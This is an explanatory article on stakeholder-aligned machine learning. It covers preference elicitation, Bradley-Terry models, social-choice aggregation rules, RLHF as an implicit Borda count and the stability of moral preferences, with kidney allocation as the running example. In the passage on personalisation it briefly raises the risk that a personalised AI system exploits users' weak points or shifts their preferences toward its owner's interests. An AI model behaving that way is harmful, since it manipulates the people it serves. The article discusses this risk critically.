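# Stakeholder-aligned machine learning and the stability of stakeholder preferences over time

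## From stakeholders' choices to a learning objective

Stakeholder-aligned machine learning is a way to build systems that make or inform decisions about people. Developers ask those with a stake in the decisions what they would prefer, fit statistical models to the answers, and combine the models into the system's objective. *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (Sheraz, Skorburg and colleagues, 2024) applied the phrase to the allocation of donor kidneys. Kidney allocation is also where researchers have most directly tested whether people's preferences are stable enough over time to serve as an objective.

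Suppose a hospital has one kidney and two patients who could both take it. The first would gain about 20 years of life from the transplant and has no children. The second would gain about 12 years and is raising two children. Doctors can check blood types, estimate the risk of rejection and predict survival. These measurements may be enough to choose between many pairs of patients, but they can't determine how many years of one person's life weigh as much as two children's need for a parent, or whether parenthood should count at all. Adopting a rule based only on life-years also means deciding that parenthood shouldn't count.

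The patient who is not chosen keeps waiting and may deteriorate or die, so *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) treats the choice as a moral one. The choice is also common, as more than 100,000 people in the United States are on waiting lists for a solid organ, according to *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026).

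People disagree about what should count. Some would let a criminal record, drug use or dependants influence the decision, while others strongly object. Sheraz and colleagues add that one person's view may also change over time. Someone still has to choose. In kidney exchanges, patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors, and *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) reports that a committee often sets the priority weights ad hoc and by an opaque formula. Without stakeholders' input, the choice therefore usually rests on a value judgement that few people see.

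A stakeholder is a person or group that makes, uses or is affected by the decisions a system makes or informs. In kidney allocation, stakeholders include patients, donors, surgeons and other hospital staff. A preference is a person's inclination to favour one option over another. Here it concerns who *should* get the organ, which may differ from what the person wants for herself. The learning objective is the quantity a system is trained to maximise or minimise, such as the number of transplants or a weighted sum of life-years gained and children supported.

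### The five steps

Deriving a learning objective from stakeholders takes five steps: choose whom to ask, ask them, model each person's answers, combine the models, and use the result to train or constrain a system. Zilberstein and colleagues carry out all five in their heart-transplant study.

They circulated a survey in academic communities, and 26 people completed it. Each participant compared pairs of hypothetical results for the whole allocation system. One question compared a system that gained 9.7 life-years per donor heart, with 53.5% of untransplanted patients surviving a year on the waiting list, with one that had 10.4 life-years and 67.4% survival but gave fewer transplants to patients from poor communities. Participants could also answer that a pair was too close to call. Software chose each question based on the earlier answers, and needed about 40 questions per person to estimate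 six weights, one for each goal of the system. The researchers then averaged the weights across participants, which is one of several possible ways to combine them. Life-years gained averaged 0.37, waiting-list survival 0.28, and the distance a heart travels only 0.04.

In the last step, they trained a neural network on three months of historical records to imitate the allocations that would have scored best in hindsight. In a simulation of the following nine months, the trained policy reached 95% of the best possible score, compared with 66% for the current US policy.

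Those two percentages measure the system against the averaged objective itself, so they show that it pursued what 26 people asked for, but not whether these were the right 26 people. Only the first step bears on that question, and it is easy to treat that step as a matter of convenience. *Whose Preferences?*, a chapter of the Stanford course Machine Learning from Human Preferences, argues that every technical choice along the way is also a choice about whose preferences matter. In its example, if the developers of an assistant for peer reviewers collect most of their data from the reviewers who write the longest reviews, the assistant learns the habits of senior academics with time to spare.

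Researchers also disagree about the second step. Zilberstein and colleagues object to asking people which of two patients should come first because, they argue, this confuses the means (an allocation rule) with the ends (what the rule achieves). Their objection is reasonable when the aim is to design a national policy. But two patients are probably easier to picture than two sets of national statistics, and the kidney studies that test stability all ask about patients.

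### Pairwise comparison and the Bradley-Terry model

A pairwise comparison asks a person to choose between two options. Developers like the format because most people can pick between two described patients, while few can say outright how many life-years a dependent child is worth. But each answer gives very little information. Developers need a model of how people make these choices to get from a few dozen answers to a judgement on patients nobody was asked about.

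The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which treats a comparison as a contest. Each option $i$ has a positive strength $p_i$, and the probability that it beats option $j$ is

$$P(i \text{ over } j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}.$$

If we write each strength as $p_i = e^{s_i}$ and call $s_i$ the option's score, the same formula becomes a logistic function of the difference between the scores:

$$P(i \text{ over } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}}.$$

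The score can be a weighted sum of the patient's features, $s_i = \sum_k w_k x_{ik}$, where $x_{ik}$ is patient $i$'s value on feature $k$ and $w_k$ is the weight on that feature. Boerstler and colleagues fit a model of this form to each participant in their kidney surveys.

Suppose a hypothetical respondent comparing the two patients from the start puts a weight of 0.10 on each life-year gained and 0.50 on each dependent child. For her, one dependent child counts as much as five life-years gained.

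- The first patient scores 0.10 × 20 + 0.50 × 0 = 2.0.
- The second scores 0.10 × 12 + 0.50 × 2 = 2.2.
- The difference, first minus second, is −0.2, so the probability that she chooses the first patient is $1/(1 + e^{0.2})$, or about 0.45.

She slightly favours the parent. If a childless patient who would gain 5 years replaces the parent, that patient scores 0.5, the difference in scores grows to 1.5, and the probability that she picks the first patient rises to about 0.82. If the two scores were equal, the probability would be exactly 0.5.

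In practice, the developer knows the choices but not the weights, and uses a fitting procedure to find the weights that make those choices most probable. The fit is rarely exact. Freedman and colleagues illustrate this with three imaginary patients, whom 100 people compare in pairs: $a$ beats $b$ 63 times, $a$ beats $c$ 72 times and $b$ beats $c$ 58 times. The best-fitting strengths are 1.00, 0.57 and 0.40, which predict 64, 71 and 59 wins. Only the ratios between strengths matter, so the model has two free numbers to match three observed ones.

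The model is simple because of its assumptions. The weighted-sum version assumes that an extra child adds the same amount regardless of the patient's other characteristics. The model also assumes that the odds of choosing one option over another stay the same when a third is added, a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives. The Machine Learning from Human Preferences course points out that real choices break this condition, for instance when one excellent paper makes the next look mediocre, and that tired or overloaded people may break it more often.

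The meaning of the probability depends on whose choices developers use to fit the model. If they fit one model to many people, 0.45 is roughly the share of people who would choose the first patient. If they fit a model to one person, 0.45 is the chance that she would choose that patient on a given occasion. The formula is the same, but only the second interpretation concerns whether a person would make the same choice each time.

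### From the Moral Machine to kidney exchange

The best-known survey of this kind is *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018). Visitors to its website saw what would happen if a self-driving car with failed brakes swerved or stayed on course, and clicked on the outcome they preferred. The scenarios varied nine factors, including the number of lives at stake, age, sex, social status and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. The site collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old.

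Awad and colleagues compared their results with the rules that a German ethics commission proposed in 2017, one of which forbids any distinction by personal features such as age. The public's preference for sparing children conflicts with that rule. The researchers did not conclude that cars should follow the majority, but they advised policymakers that a government that gives children no special status should be ready to explain why.

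Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) turned such data into a decision procedure in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*. They used about 18 million of the website's comparisons, from 1.3 million people, to learn a model of each voter, then merged these models into one summary model. A car facing a dilemma could use the summary model to predict how the voters would rank its options, and then apply a voting rule, even if the voters had never seen that dilemma or anything close to it.

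Freedman and colleagues did parallel work on kidney allocation, with far fewer people and a more modest role for the result. They first asked 100 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to name four patient attributes that an allocation policy morally ought to consider and four that it ought not to. Age was the attribute most often named as one to consider (80 mentions, against 10 as one not to consider), though the instructions had used age as an example. Behaviour affecting health, such as drinking, had 53 mentions and general health had 44. Dependants came fourth with 18, and the researchers kept only the top three.

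They gave each attribute two values. A patient was 30 or 70 years old, had drunk one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. This made eight profiles and 28 pairs. Each of 289 new workers judged all 28 pairs, for 8,092 comparisons in total. The workers chose the young, healthy, rarely drinking patient in 94.0% of the comparisons in which that profile appeared, and the old, heavily drinking patient with a history of cancer in 6.4%. On the Bradley-Terry scale, the top profile had a strength of 1, the next 0.236 and the last 0.003.

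The algorithm used these strengths only to break ties. It first found the largest number of transplants that the pool of patients and donors allowed, then picked the solution of that size with the highest total weight. It could therefore never give up two transplants to help one favoured patient. The researchers kept this limit because they had not asked anyone to compare different numbers of patients.

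Even as a tie-breaker, the ranking had a large effect. In 20 simulated runs of five years each, the ordinary algorithm matched about 62% of patients, whatever their profile. The adapted algorithm matched about the same share overall, but it matched patients with the top profile nearly twice as often as those with the bottom one. Almost all of the difference was among pairs that were already hard to match, those with a type O patient or a type AB donor.

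Noothigattu and colleagues criticise the use of these strengths as weights. If people prefer a young patient to an old one nine times out of ten, it doesn't follow that saving the young patient does nine times as much good. This seems right, and Freedman and colleagues had the same worry. They reran the simulation with weights that kept the order of the profiles but shrank the gaps to almost nothing (1, 0.999, 0.998 and so on), and the matches hardly changed. So when the weights are used only to break ties, the matches depend almost entirely on their order. The sizes of the weights would matter in a system that traded patients' life-years against one another.

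The researchers call the study a proof of concept and advise against using its weights in a real exchange. The workers may not have represented the public, and they had no expert advice on matters such as the outlook after skin cancer. They were also not the patients, donors and surgeons whom a real exchange would have to involve.

### The survey given once

The 289 workers took seven minutes on average. Each saw each pair once, on one day, and the simulation then applied their combined judgement for five years. The data cannot show whether people firmly disagreed with each other or whether many of them would have answered differently the next morning.

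*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) describes a single round of questions as the standard approach to aligning AI with moral preferences. This approach assumes, as Boerstler and colleagues explain, that people would answer the same questions the same way later, all else being equal. Someone who on Monday would give a kidney to a 33-year-old with one dependant rather than a 40-year-old with two should choose the same patient on Wednesday. When Keswani and colleagues asked people identical kidney questions on different days, the answers changed roughly 6 to 20% of the time.

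Taken literally, the assumption is stronger than the method needs, because the Bradley-Terry model already allows a respondent's answers to vary. The invented respondent above picks the parent 55% of the time, so a different answer on Wednesday would not be surprising. Only her weights have to stay the same. If a second survey put her weight on a dependent child at 0.30 instead of 0.50, the parent's score would drop from 2.2 to 1.8 while the other patient's stayed at 2.0, and she would be expected to pick the other patient 55% of the time.

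That change looks small, but an allocation system that gives the kidney to whoever has the higher score would pick the parent every time under the first survey and the childless patient every time under the second. For the easier pair, the patient who would gain 20 years against the one who would gain 5, both surveys lead to the same decision. The problem arises mostly in close cases, which are also the ones where medical data help least.

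The effect of the change on the objective depends on its cause. If the cause is noise, meaning that a person's answers vary with no lasting change in what they prefer, then part of the objective depends on which day the survey was run. Developers who repeated the survey a week later would train a different system for no good reason. If the cause is drift, a lasting change in the preference itself, then the objective was once accurate, but the better the system pursues it now, the more closely the system follows a view that stakeholders no longer hold.

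A single survey cannot distinguish between these, and the usual check on a fitted model doesn't help much. Zilberstein and colleagues ended their survey with ten extra questions and found that each person's fitted weights predicted 75.8% of the answers. This tests whether the weights describe a person who has just answered some 40 questions. Checking whether they still describe that person a month later requires asking again.

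Boerstler and colleagues think that surveying people once may be enough when the right answer is obvious to nearly everyone or a mistake would matter little. They do not extend this to kidney allocation, and hold that policy on such serious matters should not rest on studies that never checked whether people's answers change.

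## Combining several stakeholders into one objective

Zilberstein and colleagues combined the preferences of their 26 participants by averaging their weights. They could also have fitted a single model to all the answers, combined the 26 models' choices by vote, or chosen the policy that drew the weakest objections from the participants who liked it least. These methods can choose different patients even when nobody's answers change.

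Suppose three patients could receive the same kidney. Patient A would gain 20 years of life and has no children. Patients B and C are each raising two children and would gain 12 and 10 years, respectively. Sixty per cent of the stakeholders care mostly about life-years, so they rank A over B over C. The other 40 per cent care mostly about the children, so they rank B over C over A.

### Three patients, two possible winners

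If the stakeholders vote on two patients at a time, A beats B by 60 to 40 and beats C by the same margin. Voting theorists call an option that wins all its contests a Condorcet winner. The Borda count, which gives each option one point for every option ranked below it on each ballot, picks someone else. Its averages per stakeholder are:

- A: 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0 = 1.2
- B: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4
- C: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.4

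B wins because nobody ranks B last, while 40% of the stakeholders rank A last.

The right winner depends on what one expects of an aggregation rule. Social choice theory, the study of such rules, states these expectations as axioms. The Condorcet axiom requires a rule to choose the Condorcet winner whenever there is one, and the Borda count violates it here. It also violates the voting version of independence of irrelevant alternatives, under which the order of A and B should depend only on how people rank those two. If C gets an organ elsewhere and leaves the list, A scores 0.6 points and B 0.4, so A now wins, although nobody has changed their mind about A or B. This is awkward for a waiting list, which patients join and leave all the time.

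Majority contests can fail to produce a winner. If three groups of equal size ranked the patients A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, every patient would lose one contest by two to one. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that every rule for ranking three or more options has some defect of this kind. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) summarizes the theorem as showing that no rule can combine a consistent order, independence of irrelevant alternatives, the absence of a dictator and Pareto efficiency. Pareto efficiency means that if everyone prefers one option to another, the result ranks it higher. Gârbacea concludes that no way of combining different preferences is neutral between values, but concedes that the theorem covers rankings and does not formally apply to numerical scores.

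Rankings also leave out how much people mind. Suppose we could measure each group's utility, with 1 for its favourite patient and 0 for its last choice, and found these values:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger group (60%) | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Smaller group (40%) | 0 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Average over all stakeholders | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| Worse-off group | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |

Maximising average utility selects A, while maximising the utility of the worse-off group selects B. The Borda count is also an average, but it assumes equal steps between ranks. Halving the Borda points gives 0.6 for A and 0.7 for B, which is what the average utilities would be if the larger group valued B at 0.5. The two methods therefore differ here only in the value they assign to B for the larger group. Maximising average utility selects B if that value is above one third, but a developer cannot tell from rankings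 alone whether it is.

### Averaging the models

Noothigattu and colleagues merged their voter models in advance because a car has a split second to decide in an emergency. Each voter's model had weights on 23 features of an outcome. It was a Thurstone-Mosteller model, which is closely related to the Bradley-Terry model but assumes that the random part of a choice follows a normal distribution. The researchers merged the models by averaging the weights, and the car would take the option that scored highest.

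This method still includes a vote, but a theorem makes it trivial. A single model of this type implies a distribution of rankings, as if it described a population of voters. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that the option with the highest score wins or ties under any voting rule that treats all voters alike and all options alike, and never penalises an option for moving up someone's ballot. The Borda count and most other familiar rules meet these conditions. The researchers also prove that, with such a model, dropping losing options never changes the Borda winner, so the problem with patient C no longer arises.

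Averaging the weights hides the disagreement over A and B without settling it. Suppose the larger group puts a weight of 0.10 on each life-year and 0.10 on each child, and the smaller group puts 0.10 on each life-year and 1.00 on each child. These weights produce the rankings and utilities above. The average weights are 0.10 and 0.46, so A scores 2.00, B scores 2.12 and C scores 1.92. B wins, and the averaged model implies that slightly more than half of the stakeholders prefer B to A, although 60% prefer A. The choice of voting rule no longer matters because averaging the weights has taken its place.

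For the Moral Machine data, the loss looks small. On 3,000 test dilemmas, Noothigattu and colleagues compared the averaged model's choice with the Borda winner among rankings sampled from the individual voter models. The two agreed in 98.2% of the dilemmas with two options and in 95.1% of those with ten. However, both choices come from the fitted models, and nobody knows what the 1.3 million voters, who each answered only about 14 questions, would have chosen themselves. In a simulation with 20 voters and ten features, 30 answers per voter were enough to find the right winner among five options 84.3% of the time, and 100 answers raised this to 92.4%.

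The researchers accept that 14 answers may be too few and that some visitors answered carelessly, but they expect much of this noise to cancel out across voters. That is reasonable for errors that push different people's weights in different directions, but not for an error that shrinks all of a person's weights.

### The scale problem

The size of a person's fitted weights depends partly on what she cares about and partly on how predictably she answers. Suppose her choices follow

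$$P(i \text{ over } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)/\tau}},$$

where $\tau$ measures how noisy her answers are. A standard fit leaves $\tau$ out, because dividing every weight by 2 has exactly the same effect on the choices as doubling the noise. The fit therefore returns her weights divided by $\tau$. Noothigattu and colleagues fix the amount of noise at the same value for every voter, so any real difference in noise ends up in the weights.

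This does no harm when developers use the model only to predict one person's choices, but it matters when they combine several people's weights. Suppose the smaller group in the kidney example keeps the same priorities but answers less predictably, choosing B over A 65% of the time instead of 77%. Its fitted weights fall by half, to 0.05 per life-year and 0.50 per child. The averages become 0.08 and 0.26, A scores 1.60 and B scores 1.48, and the kidney goes to A. Nobody's ranking has changed, but the smaller group has lost influence because its members were tired, distracted or found the decision hard.

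People who answer inconsistently are unlikely to be a random group. Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* describes a related pattern among peer reviewers, where those whose judgements vary with fatigue and workload are disproportionately junior researchers and people with caring duties. Perfectly consistent answers cause the opposite problem. Larger weights always fit them better, so the size of the fitted weights depends on the limit the software sets. This is probably common with 14 answers and 23 features.

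The obvious remedy is to put everyone's weights on the same scale before averaging, and there are several scales to choose from. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, study averages of weight vectors that all have length 1. With this scaling, A wins in the kidney example, whether or not the smaller group's answers are noisy. But if the developers record life-years in blocks of 20 instead of single years, the vectors' lengths before rescaling change and B wins.

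Others rescale the scores instead of the weights. In *Beyond Predictions*, Vineis, Perelli and Tolomei (2025) learn a separate reward model for each stakeholder, in one case to recommend loan decisions, and have every model score outcomes between 0 and 1. This scaling makes an assumption, although they say it loses no generality. If the scale runs from each person's worst option to their best, as in the utilities above, the gap between the two counts equally for someone who barely cares and someone who cares a great deal. A survey of choices can't test this assumption, because choices show only how one person's concerns compare with each other.

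### Voting with individual models

Voting on rankings avoids the scale problem because a ballot records only the order of the options, not the size of the weights behind it. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that uses such a vote for 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh non-profit whose volunteers carry surplus food from donors to organisations such as food pantries. Someone has to decide which organisation receives each donation. Choosing a nearby pantry shortens the volunteer's drive, but a more distant one may serve poorer people or may have received nothing for weeks.

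Twenty-three people took part: three employees, six donors, eight representatives of recipient organisations and six volunteers. They first helped decide which factors should count, including travel time, the local poverty rate and the time since an organisation's last donation. Each participant then compared pairs of possible recipients, and the researchers fitted a model to that person's answers. According to Noothigattu and colleagues, some of whom worked on both projects, many participants answered as many as 100 questions, and the fitted models predicted about 90% of their choices. Participants could also write their own scoring rule, compare its results with the fitted model's, and choose which should represent them.

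When a donation comes in, every participant's model ranks the hundreds of possible recipients, and the Borda count combines the rankings. A dispatcher at the non-profit sees a short list of the highest-scoring organisations and makes the final decision. A food delivery can wait a few seconds, so this system does not need the averaged model that the car required.

The researchers let the participants decide how to divide the voting power among employees, recipients, volunteers and donors. The participants gave employees the largest share, because employees see every side of the operation, and donors the smallest. A plain headcount would have given the three employees the fewest votes.

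Lee and colleagues found that participants felt confident that the models represented their beliefs. They also report that taking part made the process seem fairer, that the algorithm distributed food more equitably, and that building it exposed inconsistencies in how the staff had been making decisions. These results are encouraging, but they come from a small group of committed people, and the researchers had chosen the participants who set the group weights.

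Group weights can decide the outcome. In the kidney example, A wins the Borda count only if the larger group holds more than two thirds of the voting power. If a hospital gave the two groups equal power regardless of size, B would win by 1.5 points to 1.0. Developers who set no weights still end up with some. Stanford points out that pooled data weight people by how much they contribute. If each member of the smaller group answered twice as many questions as each member of the larger one, that 40% of people would supply 57% of the answers, and B would beat A even in a direct contest. Weighting every person equally corrects this but makes the results less precise, because people who answered few questions then count as much as those who answered many.

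Developers also have to decide which groups to weight. They usually define groups by role, such as donors and volunteers, but people in the same role often disagree. In *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Evaluation of ML Models*, Yokota and Nakao (2025) instead asked 837 US crowdworkers to choose between two hypothetical job-matching models 20 times each, estimated how much each person cared about seven measures of accuracy and fairness, and sorted them into five clusters with similar priorities. This finds people who actually agree, but it has drawbacks for voting. The clusters depend on noisy estimates from 20 answers per person, and people won't know which cluster they are in, so they can't object if it gets too little say, as a nurse could if nurses were underweighted.

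### One model for everyone's answers

Developers can skip the individual models and fit a single one to all the answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way to train a language model on human preferences, takes this approach. Annotators choose the better of two replies to the same prompt. The developers fit one reward model to everybody's choices, often with the Bradley-Terry formula, and then train the language model to produce replies that the reward model scores highly.

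Nobody casts a ballot in this process, but under certain conditions it amounts to a Borda count. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved this in *Distributional Preference Learning*, and the main step is short. Assume that the data contain every pair of options equally often and that each option has its own score. The scores that fit best then satisfy, for every option $i$,

$$\sum_{j \neq i} q_{ij} = \sum_{j \neq i} \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}},$$

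where $q_{ij}$ is the share of answers that favour $i$ over $j$. If people answer in line with their rankings, the left side is the option's average Borda score. The right side is larger for options with higher scores, so the fitted scores must put the options in Borda order.

The left side is 1.2 for patient A, 1.4 for B and 0.4 for C. If we set C's score at 0, the best fit gives A a score of 1.24 and B 1.55. The pooled model therefore ranks B first and predicts that 42% of people prefer A to B, although 60% do in the data. It can't do better because one score per patient can't reproduce the answers of two groups with opposite priorities.

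Freedman and colleagues' kidney study fits these conditions well, since every worker judged all 28 pairs and each of the eight profiles had its own strength. Noothigattu and colleagues say that this study involved no explicit aggregation and no vote. That is true of its design, but it ranked the profiles in the same order as a Borda count of the same answers would have. Language models fit the conditions less well. Their developers choose which replies to compare, often from those an earlier version of the model tends to write, and this choice can change the result. If the data contained only comparisons between A and B, for example, A would win. The reward model is also a neural network that has to generalise across prompts.

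Because pooling behaves like a Borda count, it violates the same axioms. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) proposes replacing it with a rule that respects majorities. A maximal lottery assigns probabilities to the options so that no single option beats a random draw from them in a majority contest on average. If there is a Condorcet winner, it gets all the probability, so here the rule would always choose A. If the majorities run in a circle, the rule picks at random among the options in the circle. The researchers show that Nash learning from human feedback, a family of existing training methods, approximates this rule.

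A rule can respect majorities and still pick an option that satisfies people less on average than another would. Social choice theorists measure this loss with distortion, which is the best average utility any option could give divided by the average utility of the option the rule picks, in the worst case consistent with the data. In the example of the three patients' rankings, each person's utilities range from 0 for their last choice to 1 for their first. If a rule picks A, the worst case is that the larger group would have been almost as happy with B. B would then average nearly 1.0 against A's 0.6, a distortion of 1.67. If a rule picks B, the worst case is that the larger group sees B as hardly better than C. A would then average 0.6 against B's 0.4, a distortion of 1.5. By this measure B is slightly safer, even though A has the higher average under the utilities in the table.

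Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) applied the idea to language models in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. They assume that each person answers according to their own Bradley-Terry model. The distortion then depends on $\beta$, which measures how sharply choices respond to differences in utility. Nash learning has a distortion of about $\beta/2$, the lowest that any method can guarantee, while ordinary RLHF has at least about $\beta$. Developers normally also keep the trained model close to the one they started from, and with that restriction the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially with $\beta$ or be unbounded, depending on which pairs the annotators compare. These are worst cases over all possible populations, so they are weak evidence of how badly an actual model serves its users. They do show that the choice of which pairs to compare during data collection can affect the result as much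 as the preferences themselves.

### The worst-off group

All the rules so far allow a large enough group to outweigh a small one, but MaxMin-RLHF (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) does not. It sorts annotators into groups without asking them who they are. An algorithm assigns each annotator to the reward model that best fits her answers, refits each reward model to its annotators, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. The developers then train the language model to maximise the reward of whichever group is doing worst.

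In the researchers' tests on a seven-billion-parameter model, this raised the win rate for minority groups by more than 33% compared with ordinary RLHF, and they report no loss for the majority. That is possible when one reply can satisfy both groups, for example by being friendly and short. Allocating a kidney leaves much less room to satisfy both. In the example, the rule picks B, which raises the smaller group from 0 to 1 and lowers the larger one from 1 to 0.25.

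The rule also ignores the size of the groups. It would still pick B if the smaller group made up 1% of stakeholders, and the average utility would then be 0.26 instead of 0.99. A single person with unusual views could determine the choice if the algorithm put her in a group of her own, so the number of groups matters a great deal. Finding the worst-off group also requires comparing utilities between groups, which brings back the scale problem.

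Stanford suggests a compromise that maximises overall benefit, but only among systems that give every group at least a minimum quality $\tau$ (unrelated to the noise above). With a minimum utility of 0.2, only B qualifies. With no minimum, A wins because it has the highest average. At 0.3 none qualifies, and the developers have to lower the threshold or decide in some other way. This seems better suited to organ allocation than a pure worst-off rule because no tiny group can override everyone else and a hospital can debate the threshold in public, though someone still has to choose it.

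In *A Participatory Learning Framework for Multi-Stakeholder Decision-Making*, an earlier version of their work, Vineis and colleagues define a "compromise function" as any formula that turns the stakeholders' expected rewards into one score per action, possibly with a weight for each stakeholder. Their software tries several such functions on past data and keeps the one that does best on measures of performance and fairness that the user has selected. This helps show how much the choice of function matters in a given case, but it still involves a value judgement, because whoever selects and weights the measures is now choosing the function.

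### Do averages silence minorities?

Feffer and colleagues argue that averaging gives minorities less than their fair share. They consider two groups, each with identical members, where the minority makes up a share $\alpha$ of the population. Each group has a weight vector of length 1, and the cases that arise are spread evenly in all directions. If the angle between the vectors is $\theta$, the groups disagree on a fraction $\theta/180°$ of cases. The averaged vector lies at some angle $\varphi$ from the majority's, given by

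$$\tan \varphi = \frac{\alpha \sin\theta}{1 - \alpha + \alpha\cos\theta},$$

and the minority gets its way in a fraction $\varphi/\theta$ of the disputed cases. For a minority of 40%, this comes to 39% of disputes when the vectors are 60° apart, 34% at 120° and 26% at 150°. So the minority loses most, relative to its size, when it disagrees most.

This effect is real, but it is a limited objection to averaging because the minority would do worse if the same two groups voted on each case separately. The majority would then win every dispute and the minority would get nothing, compared with 34% under averaging. The result also depends on every vector having the same length. In the kidney example with unscaled weights, the smaller group got its way because its weights were larger. Averaging raw weights favours people with large fitted weights rather than systematically favouring the majority.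 This may be harder to defend, since those people may simply be the ones who answered most predictably.

Feffer and colleagues' results on strategic answers are more worrying. Once people know how the average works, the minority can report a more extreme view than it holds to pull the average its way, and the majority can exaggerate in the opposite direction. The majority can always cancel the minority's pull completely. The researchers prove that whenever the two groups reach a point where neither gains by changing its report again, the majority wins every dispute. For a 40% minority, such a point exists if the groups' true vectors are less than about 138° apart. Beyond that, the groups can go on adjusting their reports forever. The researchers also argue, less formally, that individuals can do all this without conspiring if they know roughly how large the groups are and which way the average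 points.

The Borda count is no less vulnerable to false reports. If the 60% falsely rank A first, C second and B last, B's score drops from 1.4 to 0.8 and A wins with 1.2. If the 40% respond by ranking C first, C wins with 1.4, and both groups get a patient they like less than B.

Whether people would misreport their preferences depends on what they stand to gain. A crowdworker who spends seven minutes answering questions about hypothetical patients has little reason to, but a transplant centre has a strong one if the answers will move its patients up or down the list. This approach is meant to consult real stakeholders like the centre. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) show that a single strategic annotator can be enough to move a language model far from what the others want. They also prove that any method that gives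 nobody a reason to misreport must, in the worst case, do $k$ times worse than the best policy, where $k$ is the number of annotators.

One defence against exaggeration is to use medians, since an extreme report moves a median no further than a moderate one on the same side. Taking the median of each weight separately gives no individual a reason to lie, but Feffer and colleagues note that in their two-group setting the majority wins every dispute, even when everyone is honest. Another defence is to draw one stakeholder at random and follow her preferences. This rewards honesty, and a 40% minority wins 40% of disputes on average. If kidneys were allocated this way, though, a patient's chances would depend on which stakeholder was drawn. Letting groups take turns would give them similar shares with less left to chance. Feffer and colleagues doubt that any better formula will be enough, and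 want stakeholders to be able to argue with each other before anyone combines their views.

### When to personalise instead

Gârbacea rejects aggregation for most of what language models do. A reward model that averages over annotators may represent a user who doesn't exist. If 60% of annotators like direct replies and 40% like careful caveats, a model trained on the pooled data will be direct with everyone. A personalised model can give both groups what they want, and Gârbacea cites gains of 15–30% over non-personalised models on LaMP, a benchmark of personalised language tasks. If A, B and C were three styles of reply instead of three patients, every stakeholder could have her favourite, and both the average and lowest utility would be 1, which no aggregation rule can match.

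The paper considers several objections. Some concern cost, and Gârbacea replies that developers can adapt a model to a user by changing only a small part of it. Another is that nobody can audit a system that behaves differently for each of a billion users. Gârbacea answers with "bounded personalization", in which tone, length and level of detail may vary but accuracy and safety rules stay the same for everyone. This is a good but incomplete answer, because someone still has to choose the shared rules. The paper proposes choosing them through open deliberation that people can contest, so a group with different preferences still has to reach one decision, and personalisation reduces the number of questions that need aggregation without eliminating them.

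The paper is less convincing on manipulation. A system with detailed information about a user's values and weak points can exploit them, or slowly shift the user's preferences towards whatever suits the system's owner. Gârbacea replies that forcing everyone into a model built for the majority is also manipulation. Even if so, a uniform model does not contain a profile of each user's vulnerabilities. The paper's proposals to let users inspect, correct and delete their profiles address the danger more directly. Gârbacea answers the objection that preferences are too unstable to learn from by saying that developers should model them in more detail and separate stable tastes from passing moods, which works only if developers can tell the two apart.

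Personalizing a model to each stakeholder doesn't help a hospital with one kidney, because it can't give the organ to patient A for the stakeholders who prefer A and to patient B for the rest. Gârbacea similarly holds that behaviour that mainly affects the user may be personal, but behaviour that affects others must be the same for everyone. The allocation of any shared resource belongs in the second category. Individual models can still be useful there, as they were at 412 Food Rescue, where each person's model was used to vote on a decision that applied to all of them.

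A shared objective can leave out some of what stakeholders care about. In *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization*, Zhou, Chen and He (2026) argue that combining goals into a single score is justified only if the goals are measurable, comparable, stable across contexts and legitimate to trade against each other. Where a trade would be illegitimate, they want a constraint instead of a weight. Their examples come from AI assistants, where a helpful answer should not make up for a breach of privacy. Freedman and colleagues' kidney algorithm already treated the number of transplants as a constraint.

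## How often people change their answers

To measure how often someone changes her answers, researchers can ask her the same questions twice, ideally without her noticing, and count how many pairs of answers differ. They can also ask each question many times and calculate her response stability, the share of times she gives her more frequent answer. Someone who chooses between the same two patients ten times and picks one of them eight times has a response stability of 80%.

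### What the percentages mean

Response stability can't fall below 50%, because one of the two answers must make up at least half of the total. People with no preference usually score higher. If someone chooses by flipping a fair coin at each of ten presentations, she gets exactly five heads only about a quarter of the time, and her more frequent answer makes up 62% of the total on average. Over 20 presentations the average is 59%. Someone with a weak preference, who picks A 60% of the time, averages 65% over ten presentations, so a score in the sixties is weak evidence of whether a person prefers either patient.

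Asking people the same question twice gives a different figure for the same behaviour. If a person picks A with probability $p$ each time, independently of her other answers, two of her answers differ with probability $2p(1-p)$.

| Probability of picking A | Average response stability over ten presentations | Probability that two answers differ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 62% | 50% |
| 0.60 | 65% | 48% |
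| 0.80 | 80% | 32% |
| 0.90 | 90% | 18% |
| 0.99 | 99% | 2% |

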